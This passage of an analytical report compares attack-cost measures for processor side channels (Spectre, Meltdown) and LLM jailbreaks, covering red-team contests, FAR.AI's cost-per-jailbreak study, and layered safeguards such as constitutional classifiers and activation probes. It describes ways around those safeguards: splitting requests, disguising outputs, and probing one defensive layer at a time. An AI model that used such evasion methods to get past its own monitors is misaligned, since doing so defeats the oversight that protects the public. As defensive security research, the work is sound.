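In a hypothetical example, an attack takes 5 queries per attempt and works half the time, so a success takes 10 queries on average. After the developer adds a safeguard, an attempt takes 40 queries and works 2% of the time, so a success takes 2,000 queries on average, 200 times as many as before. The success rate fell only by a factor of 25, which leaves out the eightfold increase in queries per attempt.

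The number of queries an attacker needs varies widely around the average. An attacker limited to 2,000 queries gets 50 attempts and has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. One attacker in fifty succeeds on the first attempt, after 40 queries.

The formula also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. When the V8 team refined its variant 4 attack, the number of attempts per success fell from 10,000 to 5 on the same processors. A cost per success therefore applies only to one version of an attack, and it can fall a long way without any change to the target.

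The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its safety tests, reports how often attack attempts succeed against current models. In a public contest from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke their safeguards 157,308 times, or about once every 36 messages (2.8%). The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

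Hardly any participant's results matched the average, though. Only 1,179 of them achieved any breaks, averaging more than 130 each. The other three-quarters each sent about 1,000 messages without success, if they sent as many as the average participant. What counts as an attempt also differs between tests. In the contest, an attempt is one message, while Gray Swan's benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse include attacks that run over several turns. On those benchmarks, one attempt broke GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time for chemical requests and 2.9% for biological ones, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

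### Hours of expert time

Skilled attackers spend most of their effort on thinking, which a count of queries misses. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models in cooperation with their developers, records how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. Finding a jailbreak took 10 minutes of expert time for the first system and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. Both jailbreaks obtained answers to requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects.

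The two times measure somewhat different work. Against the first system, the testers found and applied a publicly known attack, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing it. Against the second, they had to develop a new attack. The fortyfold gap is still a fair measure of what changed for this team, since the known attack presumably no longer sufficed.

The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and its jailbreaks obtained information almost as accurate as a similarly capable model would give with no safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the testing team, reports that the time needed to jailbreak a model varies greatly by subject and company. One model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, some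 took around 30 minutes and others around 5 hours.

More capable models were not much harder to break. Using attacks from a public competition run with Gray Swan, the institute plotted each model's resistance against its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, meaning that a straight-line fit to the GPQA scores accounts for just under 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies said the trend was positive but small next to the fortyfold change, which he attributed to companies' investment in classifiers and targeted training. He also called GPQA a flawed measure of capability. The result rules out a strong link between resistance and GPQA scores, but other measures of capability could still show one.

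Davies also called attack time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the attacker, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its staff. Davies said that his team came up with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress, so an hour of its time in late 2025 probably achieved more than an hour in 2024. If so, the comparison understates how much the defences improved, because defences that improved only as fast as the testers would show no change in hours.

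### What FAR.AI paid per jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, priced the search for working attacks in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested flagship models from four companies with the same collection of ready-made attacks. They built these attacks from 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester assembled another 500 by hand.

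Timm and colleagues screened the variants in three stages because running every variant on every harmful request would have cost too much. They first tried each variant on eight requests in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If a variant worked on at least half of the eight requests in a field, they tried it on 24 new requests in that field. If it worked on at least half of those, they ran it on the field's full set of 72. They counted a variant as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one field.

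| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert-built variants | Average cost per random find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Each dollar figure applies the cost-per-success formula to the whole search, dividing the team's spending on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks the team found. Multiplying each figure by that number gives spending of roughly $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the difference between Grok's $58 and Gemini's $278 comes from the team finding 3.5 times as many jailbreaks for Grok. The rest comes from the higher bill for testing Gemini, which depends on the company's prices and the length of the answers as well as on the model's safeguards.

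Expertise affected the success rate more than the choice between Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did. On Grok, 77% of the expert's variants were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. If both kinds of variant cost the same to test, using the expert's variants would cut the cost per success by a factor of about 12 on Grok and 26 on Gemini, not counting the expert's pay.

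Three automated judges, all running on a smaller OpenAI model, decided whether each response counted as a success. On 600 responses that people had also labelled, the judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes. There are therefore probably more universal jailbreaks than the table shows, and the cost of finding one is probably lower.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result by describing $58 as enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field. A jailbreak needed to pass in only one field to count. The technical report lists no variant that reached the threshold in biology for either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. This fits the UK institute's finding that developers defend biology best. The announcement also gives a cost of $24 for Grok in the cyber field alone. A single field can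 cost less than the overall average because the overall count includes each jailbreak only once, even if it works in several fields.

Real attackers may need only one jailbreak and would stop when they had it, so Timm and colleagues estimated their costs separately. The modelled attacker tries each variant on 8 requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and runs the survivors on about 100 requests to confirm that they are reliable. The estimate also adjusts for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas. This attacker would pay $102 to $206 for a jailbreak of Grok 4.5, depending on the field, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaving out biology. Skipping the quick screen and testing every variant in full would raise the cost several times, to $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

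All these prices cover little beyond the use of the models. They exclude the specialist work needed to build FAR.AI's toolkit, the attackers' own time, and the risk of losing accounts for sending large numbers of harmful requests. Timm and colleagues therefore offer the figures as a comparison between models, not as an estimate of what an outsider would pay. They did not check whether the harmful answers were correct.

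### A lower bound when testers find nothing

Dividing by the number of jailbreaks found is impossible when that number is zero. A search that fails can still limit how common working attacks are. Suppose a share p of all the variants in the collection would work. The chance that n random variants all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how large p could be before such a run of failures became too unlikely, usually less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

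p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

This is called the rule of three. After 1,000 failures, p is probably no higher than 0.3%, or one variant in 333. An attacker testing variants from the same collection at random should expect to test at least 333 before one works. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing one variant gives a minimum price for the attack. FAR.AI's version of this calculation gives about $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

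The minimum cost depends on how long the testers searched. If they had tried twice as many variants and still found nothing, the minimum would have doubled even though the models were the same. It also cannot show which of two models with the same minimum is harder to break. The technical report gives $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in all five fields, and for Grok 4.5 in biology, although Grok was the cheapest model to break overall.

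The announcement contrasts $58 with more than $14,000, but the two figures come from different calculations. In the estimate for an attacker who needs one jailbreak, Grok's median across the five fields is $164, which makes the gap at least 87-fold.

A more serious limit is that FAR.AI tested only static attacks, which follow a script fixed in advance. An adaptive attacker adjusts each attempt based on how the target responded to the last one. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because running a new search against each model would have cost too much across so many variants and requests. They note that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust targets, where static attacks stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for the two models in which FAR.AI found no jailbreaks. Even the 500 expert-built variants were not tailored to any of the models.

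Earlier evidence suggests that the difference can be very large. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), whose adaptive attacks bypassed 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time, although the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The UK institute's specialists also adapt their attacks as they go, and they broke every system they tested. FAR.AI's zeros are good evidence that someone with public tricks and a few thousand dollars will probably fail against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but they give little idea of how much a patient specialist would have to spend.

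### Computation as a common unit

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure attack cost by counting floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Unlike dollars or hours, this count does not depend on companies' prices or on who is doing the work. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens, which are words or parts of words, takes about 2 × N × L operations. A 250-token answer from a model with 8 billion parameters therefore takes about 4 trillion operations. The count includes the target model, any second model that helps write the attack, and the model that judges the answers.

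A "risk-compute curve" plots the share of requests an attack has broken against the average computation spent per request. One summary figure is the computation at which half the requests have been broken. Another is the average risk gained per operation, which remains useful when an attack never breaks half the requests.

One study ran three published attacks on ten open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, allowing at most ten queries per request. In the Qwen2.5 family, the attack that used the most computation needed 20 trillion operations to break half the requests on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 400 trillion on the 7-billion-parameter model. The attack that used the least needed 8 trillion and 23 trillion. Within ten queries, this lighter attack still broke 94% of requests on the larger model, compared with 99% on the smaller one. An attacker free to choose would use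 the lighter attack, so the twentyfold increase for the heaviest one adds little protection.

Much of that increase also comes from measuring attacks by the computation they use. Each query to a larger model takes more computation, roughly in proportion to the model's size, so the total would have grown considerably even if the larger model had been just as easy to fool. An attacker who runs the model on their own machine must supply that extra computation. If a company hosts the model, the company does the computing and the attacker pays whatever the company charges.

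Curves for several attacks can show effects that a single success rate would hide. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. The training cut the success rate of an attack that rewrites its prompt after each response from 98% to 75%. It barely changed the success rate of the lowest-cost attack, and it raised that of the highest-cost attack from 36% to 67%. The researchers think the training did not prepare the model for the odd strings of text that the highest-cost attack produces, because it used only natural-language prompts. In the retrained model, attack cost also varied about fivefold by subject and was highest for harassment and lowest for cybercrime.

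In another test, the researchers prepared an attack on a small model and used it on a larger one, as an attacker might do with a hosted model whose weights are secret. It worked on 15% of requests. The success rate rose quickly over the first few steps and then levelled off, and more computation on the small model did not help. The simple cost-per-success formula would give an average of about seven attempts, but it does not work here because the attack succeeded early on some requests and might never have succeeded on the others, however much effort the attacker made.

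Counting operations leaves out human effort. A person who spends a week devising a clever prompt and sends it once is counted as doing less work than a program that sends ten dull ones. Ehghaghi and colleagues also did not test attacks tailored to a particular defence, or any of the leading hosted models, so their results are more useful for learning how to measure attack cost than for judging the products people use.

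### Discounting slow successes

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, count only queries to the target, for a practical reason. Each one gives the company running the model another chance to notice the attack and step in. Computation on the attacker's own machine gives it no such chance. They keep the familiar success rate but subtract a penalty from each success that took more than one query:

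score = max(0, S − c × (K / N)²)

S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, K is the number of queries after the first, and N is the most the test allows. Menon and Cheng set c, the size of the penalty, to 0.2. A success on the first query scores 1, one that uses half the allowed queries scores 0.95, and one that uses all of them scores 0.8. The final score is the average over all requests.

Menon and Cheng tested the discounted success rate on three small, older open models. Against Zephyr, an attack that refines its prompt over 20 rounds had a success rate of 60% and a discounted rate of 48%. A single-query attack scored about 61% on both measures. The discounted rate separates these two attacks even though their success rates are nearly equal, as Menon and Cheng intended.

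The penalty poorly measures how much more effort an attack took. It removes at most a fifth of a success's value, so an attack that needs hundreds of queries still scores at least 80% as well as one that needs a single query and succeeds equally often. The formula also divides K by each attack's own allowance. The 20-round attack always used its full allowance, so it lost 20% of its score on every model, while an attack with an allowance of 250 rounds lost only 15% to 16%. The 20-round attack's penalty therefore reflects how the experiment was set up, not how quickly the attack succeeded. A plain count of queries beside the success rate would be more informative. The penalty is meant to represent how likely a company is to detect an attack at any given query, but Menon and Cheng did not test this.

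### Leak rate, access and preparation

Processor researchers describe the difficulty of an attack with several facts instead of one score. They report how many bytes per second it leaks, what the attacker must already be able to do on the machine, and how much preparation comes first. The time to steal a secret is then

total time = preparation + size of the secret ÷ leak rate

Horn's two Spectre demonstrations leaked data at similar speeds, but variant 1 needed only seconds of preparation, while variant 2 needed 10 to 30 minutes. Preparation takes up nearly all the time when the target is a 32-byte encryption key, so stealing the key takes 150 to 450 times as long with variant 2. Leak rates alone don't show this difference.

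A lower leak rate can also make a mitigation look more effective than it is. The V8 team's attack was about a hundred times slower with a coarse timer than with a precise one, but it would still leak a 32-byte key in about three seconds. None of these numbers includes the months of expert work behind the first demonstration, just as FAR.AI's prices exclude the cost of its toolkit.

Required access is harder to measure on a single scale. Running a program on the victim's computer, renting a virtual machine on the same hardware and getting someone to open a web page differ in kind, and which is easiest depends on the attacker. Access also makes a large difference for AI models. According to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, because an attacker who has the weights can remove the safeguards directly.

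The division between preparation and leak rate also applies to universal jailbreaks. The UK institute's 7 hours and FAR.AI's $58 both measure preparation, the search for a method that works. After that, each answer may take little more time or money than an ordinary query. If someone searches for 7 hours and then asks 100 questions, the search averages about 4 minutes per answer, and anyone who gets the method from them doesn't have to search at all.

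AI testers have no standard unit like the byte, which is the same size whichever processor leaks it. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak that works on 75% of its requests, while Gray Swan counts single breaks, and neither count reflects how much a given answer would help a criminal. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a severity rating based on a jailbreak's ease of use, the capability an attacker gains, and the range of requests it covers.

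## Checks on dangerous operations and requests

The most direct way to make an attack harder is to put a check just before the step the attacker depends on. Programmers and compilers add such checks to software wherever the processor's wrong guess could leak data. AI developers use safety classifiers for the same purpose.

### Index masking

Index masking protects against variant 1 by making the speculative read itself safe, using arithmetic that the processor carries out instead of guessing. For a list of 16 items, it works like this:

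1. The program receives a position, such as 5,000.
2. It keeps only the last four binary digits of that number. Positions from 0 to 15 stay the same, while 5,000 becomes 8.
3. If the processor wrongly guesses that the bounds check will pass, it reads item 8 of the list instead of a secret elsewhere in memory.

This simple mask is exact only when the list's length is a power of two. A list of 10 items, for example, needs four binary digits, so positions 10 to 15 still get through. Canella and colleagues note that masking in WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, limits how far past the end a read can go but does not prevent such reads entirely. Other versions of the mask guarantee a position within the list.

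Programmers usually add masks to an operating system by hand, while a browser engine can add them to all the JavaScript it compiles. If the programmers miss even one lookup whose position an attacker controls, variant 1 may still work there.

Compilers can also insert speculative load hardening, which blanks out values after the processor guesses a branch wrongly, as the V8 team's most general masking does. According to *dfence*, the original version masked only the addresses or results of memory reads, so researchers later had to extend it to every other value that could leak.

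### Speculation barriers

A barrier, usually lfence on Intel and AMD chips, is an instruction that makes the processor wait. The program places it after the check that compares the requested position with the list's length, and the processor executes nothing further until the comparison finishes. If the position is out of range, the read never starts.

Which attacks a barrier blocks depends on where it is placed. The V8 team put barriers at branches, which did not help against variant 4 because that attack does not need a mispredicted branch. A barrier between a read and the instruction that would leak its value stops variant 4 as well. Even a well-placed lfence does not block everything, though. Canella and colleagues cite experiments in which the processor kept fetching and decoding the instructions after the barrier without executing them, which can leave traces in the instruction cache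 and elsewhere.

A compiler could put a barrier at every branch, but the program could then run slower than it would on a processor with no branch prediction. Developers therefore have to identify which branches need barriers in every layer of software. If they miss one, the processor still speculates past it.

### Retpolines

An attacker using variant 2 can make speculation skip a mask or a barrier by mistraining the predictor for indirect jumps, whose destination the program looks up as it runs. Google's retpoline replaces each indirect jump with a sequence that uses a different predictor, the one for returns from functions:

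1. The program calls a short routine. The processor notes the address just after the call as the place to return to, and the compiler has put a harmless endless loop there.
2. The routine overwrites the return address saved in memory with the jump's real destination.
3. The routine executes a return. The processor predicts a return to the loop and speculates there, where it can do no damage.
4. The real address arrives from memory, and the processor leaves the loop for the correct destination.

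The compiler inserts retpolines, so software makers have to recompile their programs and convert any hand-written machine code separately. If they miss an indirect jump, an attacker can still mistrain it and steer speculation to a useful fragment of the victim's code.

Linux and Windows turned retpolines on by default on affected machines. Canella and colleagues report that Intel's Skylake and newer processors may still predict a return with the same predictor that retpolines are meant to avoid. The operating system works around this by filling the return predictor with a harmless address whenever execution enters the kernel. Retpolines can also set off false alarms in Intel's newer protection for jumps and returns, so chips with that protection restrict the predictor in hardware instead.

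### Tools that catch a missing check

Developers have worked on the Linux kernel's Spectre defences for years, but Baumann and colleagues report that attacks still sometimes get through, including some that can read all of a program's memory. They attribute such failures to implementation mistakes, poor compromises between security and speed, and unclear or overoptimistic assumptions about the attacker.

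The method in *dfence* catches a forgotten check before the program runs. Its new instruction, dfence x, holds back only the value in register x until the processor has settled every guess that the value depends on. Instructions that do not need x continue.

The accompanying verification tool gives each register two labels, one for normal execution and one for speculation, each either "public" or "secret". Any value loaded from memory counts as secret under speculation, because the processor could have fetched anything after a wrong guess. A dfence instruction resets the speculative label to match the normal one. The tool rejects a program that uses a register to choose a memory address or a branch unless both of the register's labels are public, so a forgotten dfence causes an error message rather than a leak.

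This guarantee holds only if the program respects memory limits in normal execution and another defence deals with variant 2. The researchers also tested the method on cryptographic code, where programmers can say exactly which values are secret. That is much harder in ordinary software.

*Triosecuris*, the defence that Baumann and colleagues proved correct, has the compiler harden the whole program, so nobody has to decide which parts are risky. It also compares each landing point with the one intended address, which is more exact than earlier checks. FineIBT, for example, lets a jump land on any function in an approved set, so an attacker can pick the wrong function from that set.

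### A request's path through the safeguards

Chat models offer no such exact condition to test, so their developers estimate whether a request or answer is harmful. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system that Anthropic built with a classifier on each side of the model. A request goes through four stages:

1. **Input screening.** One classifier reads the prompt. It blocks harmful requests, and also prompts that try to agree on a code that would make the answer unreadable to the output check.
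2. **Generation.** The model starts to answer, or refuses because of its own training.
3. **Output screening.** After every token, a second classifier estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful.
4. **Blocking.** If that estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer partway through.

Checking token by token lets people read an answer as the model writes it, but the software around the classifier has to react immediately. During testing, a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and for a while one tester seemed to have beaten the whole system.

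### Training a classifier from written rules

The "constitution" in the name is a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. For chemical weapons, allowed content includes explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medicines, while blocked content includes how to acquire and purify restricted chemicals.

Sharma and colleagues used a language model without safety training to write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They translated and paraphrased this material and rewrote some of it in the style of known jailbreaks. They also used a model to generate new attacks from descriptions of existing techniques. After adding a pool of harmless examples, they trained other language models to tell harmful material from harmless.

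When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate fresh training data. Listing allowed content keeps the classifier from learning to block a whole subject. But the finished classifier relies on what it learned from examples, not on the rules themselves, so it can get a case wrong even where the rules are clear.

### Red-teaming the first version

Red-teaming means having people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to do this, and about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An automated grader passed an answer if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

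The researchers estimated from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions. When the grader required full detail, no report answered more than five. Many of the better results came from exploiting the grader, for instance by giving very long answers that happened to mention the right topics.

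This prototype was too strict to sell, since it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A public demonstration in February 2025 gave a less favourable result. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four people got detailed answers to all eight questions in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

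Both tests gave attackers some help they would not normally have. Participants could learn from the grader which answers were good enough, and during the demonstration Anthropic did not fix the classifiers as people found weaknesses.

### Context, stages and internal signals

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in the first version. Attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces to get it past the input classifier. They could also have the model disguise its answer to get it past the output classifier, which checked answers without the question.

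These tricks made the answers worse. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that someone could find a disguise that lowered accuracy less.

The system changed in three ways. An **exchange classifier** reads the answer together with the prompt, so a disguise has to work even when the question is visible. **Staged screening** runs every exchange through a check that takes little compute and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The first stage doesn't refuse anything itself, so it can flag far more exchanges than a product could reasonably block. A **linear probe** reads the model's internal signals as the model writes.

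At each token, a model produces long lists of numbers inside its layers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results, and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here, a is the list of internal values, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. In training, the researchers averaged the totals over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger an alarm. They also gave the most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. Otherwise, the probe would have learned to flag the harmless opening of any conversation that later turned harmful. The model computes the internal values anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

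The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probe checks all exchanges and passes about 5.5% of them to an external classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

The table shows how successive versions did in red-teaming. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

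| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Universal jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Two external stages | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | None in the main program |
| Probe plus external classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | None |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. They found vulnerabilities at a lower rate than in the first system, but this comparison is based on very few vulnerabilities. If the final system had been as easy to break as the first, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds. Expert testers outside the main program found universal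 jailbreaks for the system with two external stages, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Similar layers at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. Fast classifiers identify conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a model trained to reason about safety rules then determines whether to block the answer. For higher-risk uses of the two larger GPT-5.6 models, classifiers also monitor internal signals. If they detect a warning pattern, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to resume.

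On deliberately difficult test cases, OpenAI's monitoring caught 94.8% of the biological material it should have flagged and 80.6% of the cybersecurity material. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one initially let an attacker solve 10% of a set of hacking tasks with all safeguards active, but none after OpenAI made fixes.

Human testers at the UK AI Security Institute got further, finding universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks did not seem to reduce the model's abilities. OpenAI fixed the ones it received, but the institute expected that more testing would reveal similar ones.

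OpenAI put more work into GPT-6 Astra's own refusals. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Google (2026) likewise combines training with safety filters outside the model.

### The safety margin

A classifier gives each request a score, and the developer creates the safety margin by lowering the threshold at which blocking starts. The four categories that Anthropic uses for cybersecurity requests show where the margin falls for Claude Fable 5:

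| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models cannot | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already can | Allow many, but block a large share as a margin |
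| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, fixing known flaws | Allow, with some false positives |

To illustrate the margin with made-up scores, suppose typical requests in the four categories score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a jailbreak lowers any score by 0.2. With the threshold at 0.5, the jailbreak gets a high-risk request through by lowering its score from 0.6 to 0.4. With the threshold at 0.25, that request stays blocked, and the jailbreak unblocks only the low-risk request, whose score falls from 0.3 to 0.1. A jailbreak that lowers scores by 0.7 would get everything through at either threshold, so the margin offers little protection against a strong universal jailbreak.

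In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users for almost three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass had reached only the margin. In the company's tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

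That evidence supports the company's account of this bypass, though it comes from the company whose product was at stake. The case also shows that the line between high-risk and low-risk requests is hard to draw, because the risk of finding a flaw depends partly on what other available models can do. The request doesn't contain that information, and the classification can change when a competitor releases a better model.

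### Exact conditions, estimates and layers

AI developers can copy the placement of processor checks, but not their guarantees. A mask or a *Triosecuris* check tests an exact condition at a known place. If its assumptions hold, an attacker cannot get past it by trying different inputs, so the defender's main problem is putting a check everywhere one is needed. Safety classifiers can screen every request and every token, but they estimate meaning and can be wrong anywhere, so an attacker can keep rewording a request until the classifier makes a mistake.

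Defenders try to make up for imperfect checks by stacking several layers against the same attack. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attempts. If their failures are independent, an attempt gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. An attacker would need 1,000 attempts on average, compared with 10 against a single layer.

Now suppose that 5% of attempts use a disguise that fools all three layers. Each layer still misses 10% of attempts overall, but slightly more than 5% now get past all three. The attacker needs about 20 attempts, so the two extra layers have doubled the number needed instead of multiplying it by 100.

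Real layers seem to fall somewhere between these cases. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their red-team prompts against different combinations of safeguards. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, 14% after refusal training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Each classifier stopped most of what got past the earlier layers. However, these were old prompts, and an attacker facing a given combination would look for a weakness that its layers share.

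Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly their classifiers ranked about 7,000 jailbreak attempts by how suspicious they looked. The probe and an external classifier agreed less than two external classifiers did, and combining the probe with the external classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two external ones. The improvement may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the best weights using the test data. The probe also learned from another Constitutional Classifier's scores, so it could have inherited some of that classifier's mistakes. OpenAI trains its models' refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely.

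Staged screening does not multiply the effort an attack takes in this way, because an exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If each stage independently catches 95% of attacks, the two together catch only about 90%. Developers compensate by setting a low threshold for flagging at the first stage. Anthropic's probe escalates about 110 times as many exchanges as the full system blocks.

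The effort an attack takes also depends on whether the attacker can tell which layer blocked a request. If so, they can work on one layer at a time. If the resulting tricks can then be combined, the three independent layers in the example take about 30 attempts instead of 1,000. The UK institute's testers could see the verdicts of OpenAI's classifiers and the reasoning of its safety monitor, which probably helps explain why they often needed only hours.

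## Separating secrets and dangerous capabilities from untrusted users

A check leaves the secret in place, so anyone who bypasses the check can reach it. Engineers therefore also tried moving secrets away from attackers. Chrome's security team summarized the idea on a Black Hat conference slide: "Must keep data worth stealing out of attacker's process." An attack may still work after the move, but the attacker gains little.

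### Page-table isolation

Page-table isolation takes the kernel's memory out of each program's address space, so the supervisor bit is no longer all that protects it. Page tables are the lists a processor uses to translate a program's addresses into places in physical memory. With this mitigation, each program has two sets:

1. While the program runs, the processor uses a set that covers the program's own memory and the small amount of kernel code needed to enter the kernel.
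2. When the program asks the kernel for something, that code switches to a set that covers the whole kernel.
3. Before the program resumes, the kernel switches back.

A Meltdown read now fails because the processor has no translation for the kernel's addresses, and so no value to pass to the next instruction. This boundary was easy to draw, since an operating system tracks exactly which pages belong to the kernel. The mitigation does not stop Spectre attacks on the kernel, because in those attacks the kernel's own code reads the data while its full page tables are active.

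### Why browsers moved to separate processes

Chrome had long displayed web pages in restricted processes called renderers, but pages from different sites could share a renderer. A hostile page could embed a frame from a bank, and the browser would load both into the same address space. Only checks inside the renderer kept the hostile page's scripts from reading the bank's frame, and Spectre bypasses such checks.

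*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) compares the responses that browser makers tried. One was to make clocks coarser, to 20 microseconds or even a millisecond, and to disable a form of shared memory that scripts can use to build a clock. Scripts could still build clocks in other ways, and the change disrupted legitimate web applications such as AutoCAD. Another response was the kind of compiler defence that the V8 team gave up on. Site isolation keeps other sites' data out of a script's process, on the assumption that the script can read everything in it.

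The browser's main process works out which site each document belongs to and sends it to a renderer reserved for that site. An embedded frame from another site runs in its own renderer, and the page around it holds only a placeholder for the frame. The main process also withholds other sites' HTML, XML and JSON files when it can confirm the file type. Without this protection, a hostile page could bring a bank's account data into its own process by requesting it as though it were an image.

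Site isolation took almost 450,000 lines of code. Reis and colleagues compared equal groups of Windows users in October 2018 and found that it raised the median number of renderers from 4.4 to 6.2. Each renderer was smaller, so total memory use rose by only 9% to 13%, and pages took at most 2.25% longer to show their first content. Where site isolation was on, Chrome restored its precise clocks and removed the compiler mitigations. According to Chromium's documentation, site isolation has been on by default for all sites since Chrome 67 on desktop, and since Chrome 77 on Android for sites that users log into.

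Site isolation mitigates all four main Spectre families when the target data would otherwise be in the attacker's process, but not when the data is in another process or the kernel. Pages can still load other sites' images and media, and in the months after launch researchers reported 14 bugs that let an attacker steal them. Another bug let a hostile page get into a victim site's renderer process. Subdomains of one site still share a process, because up to 13.4% of page loads use an old feature that would break if Chrome separated them.

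### Clearing what users leave behind

Separate processes still take turns on the same hardware. In variant 2, an attacker can train the branch predictor in one process and influence the program that runs next. The operating system can prevent this by telling the processor to discard its predictions when switching between programs that must be protected from each other. Another family of attacks, microarchitectural data sampling, reads leftover data from small buffers used for transfers to and from memory. On affected chips, the operating system overwrites those buffers before it hands control to a less trusted program.

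Clearing a core's buffers between programs works only if the programs take turns. Many processors run two programs on one core at the same time, and both use the same buffers. Reis and colleagues therefore suggest keeping untrusted code off a core that is also running something sensitive.

### Vetted users

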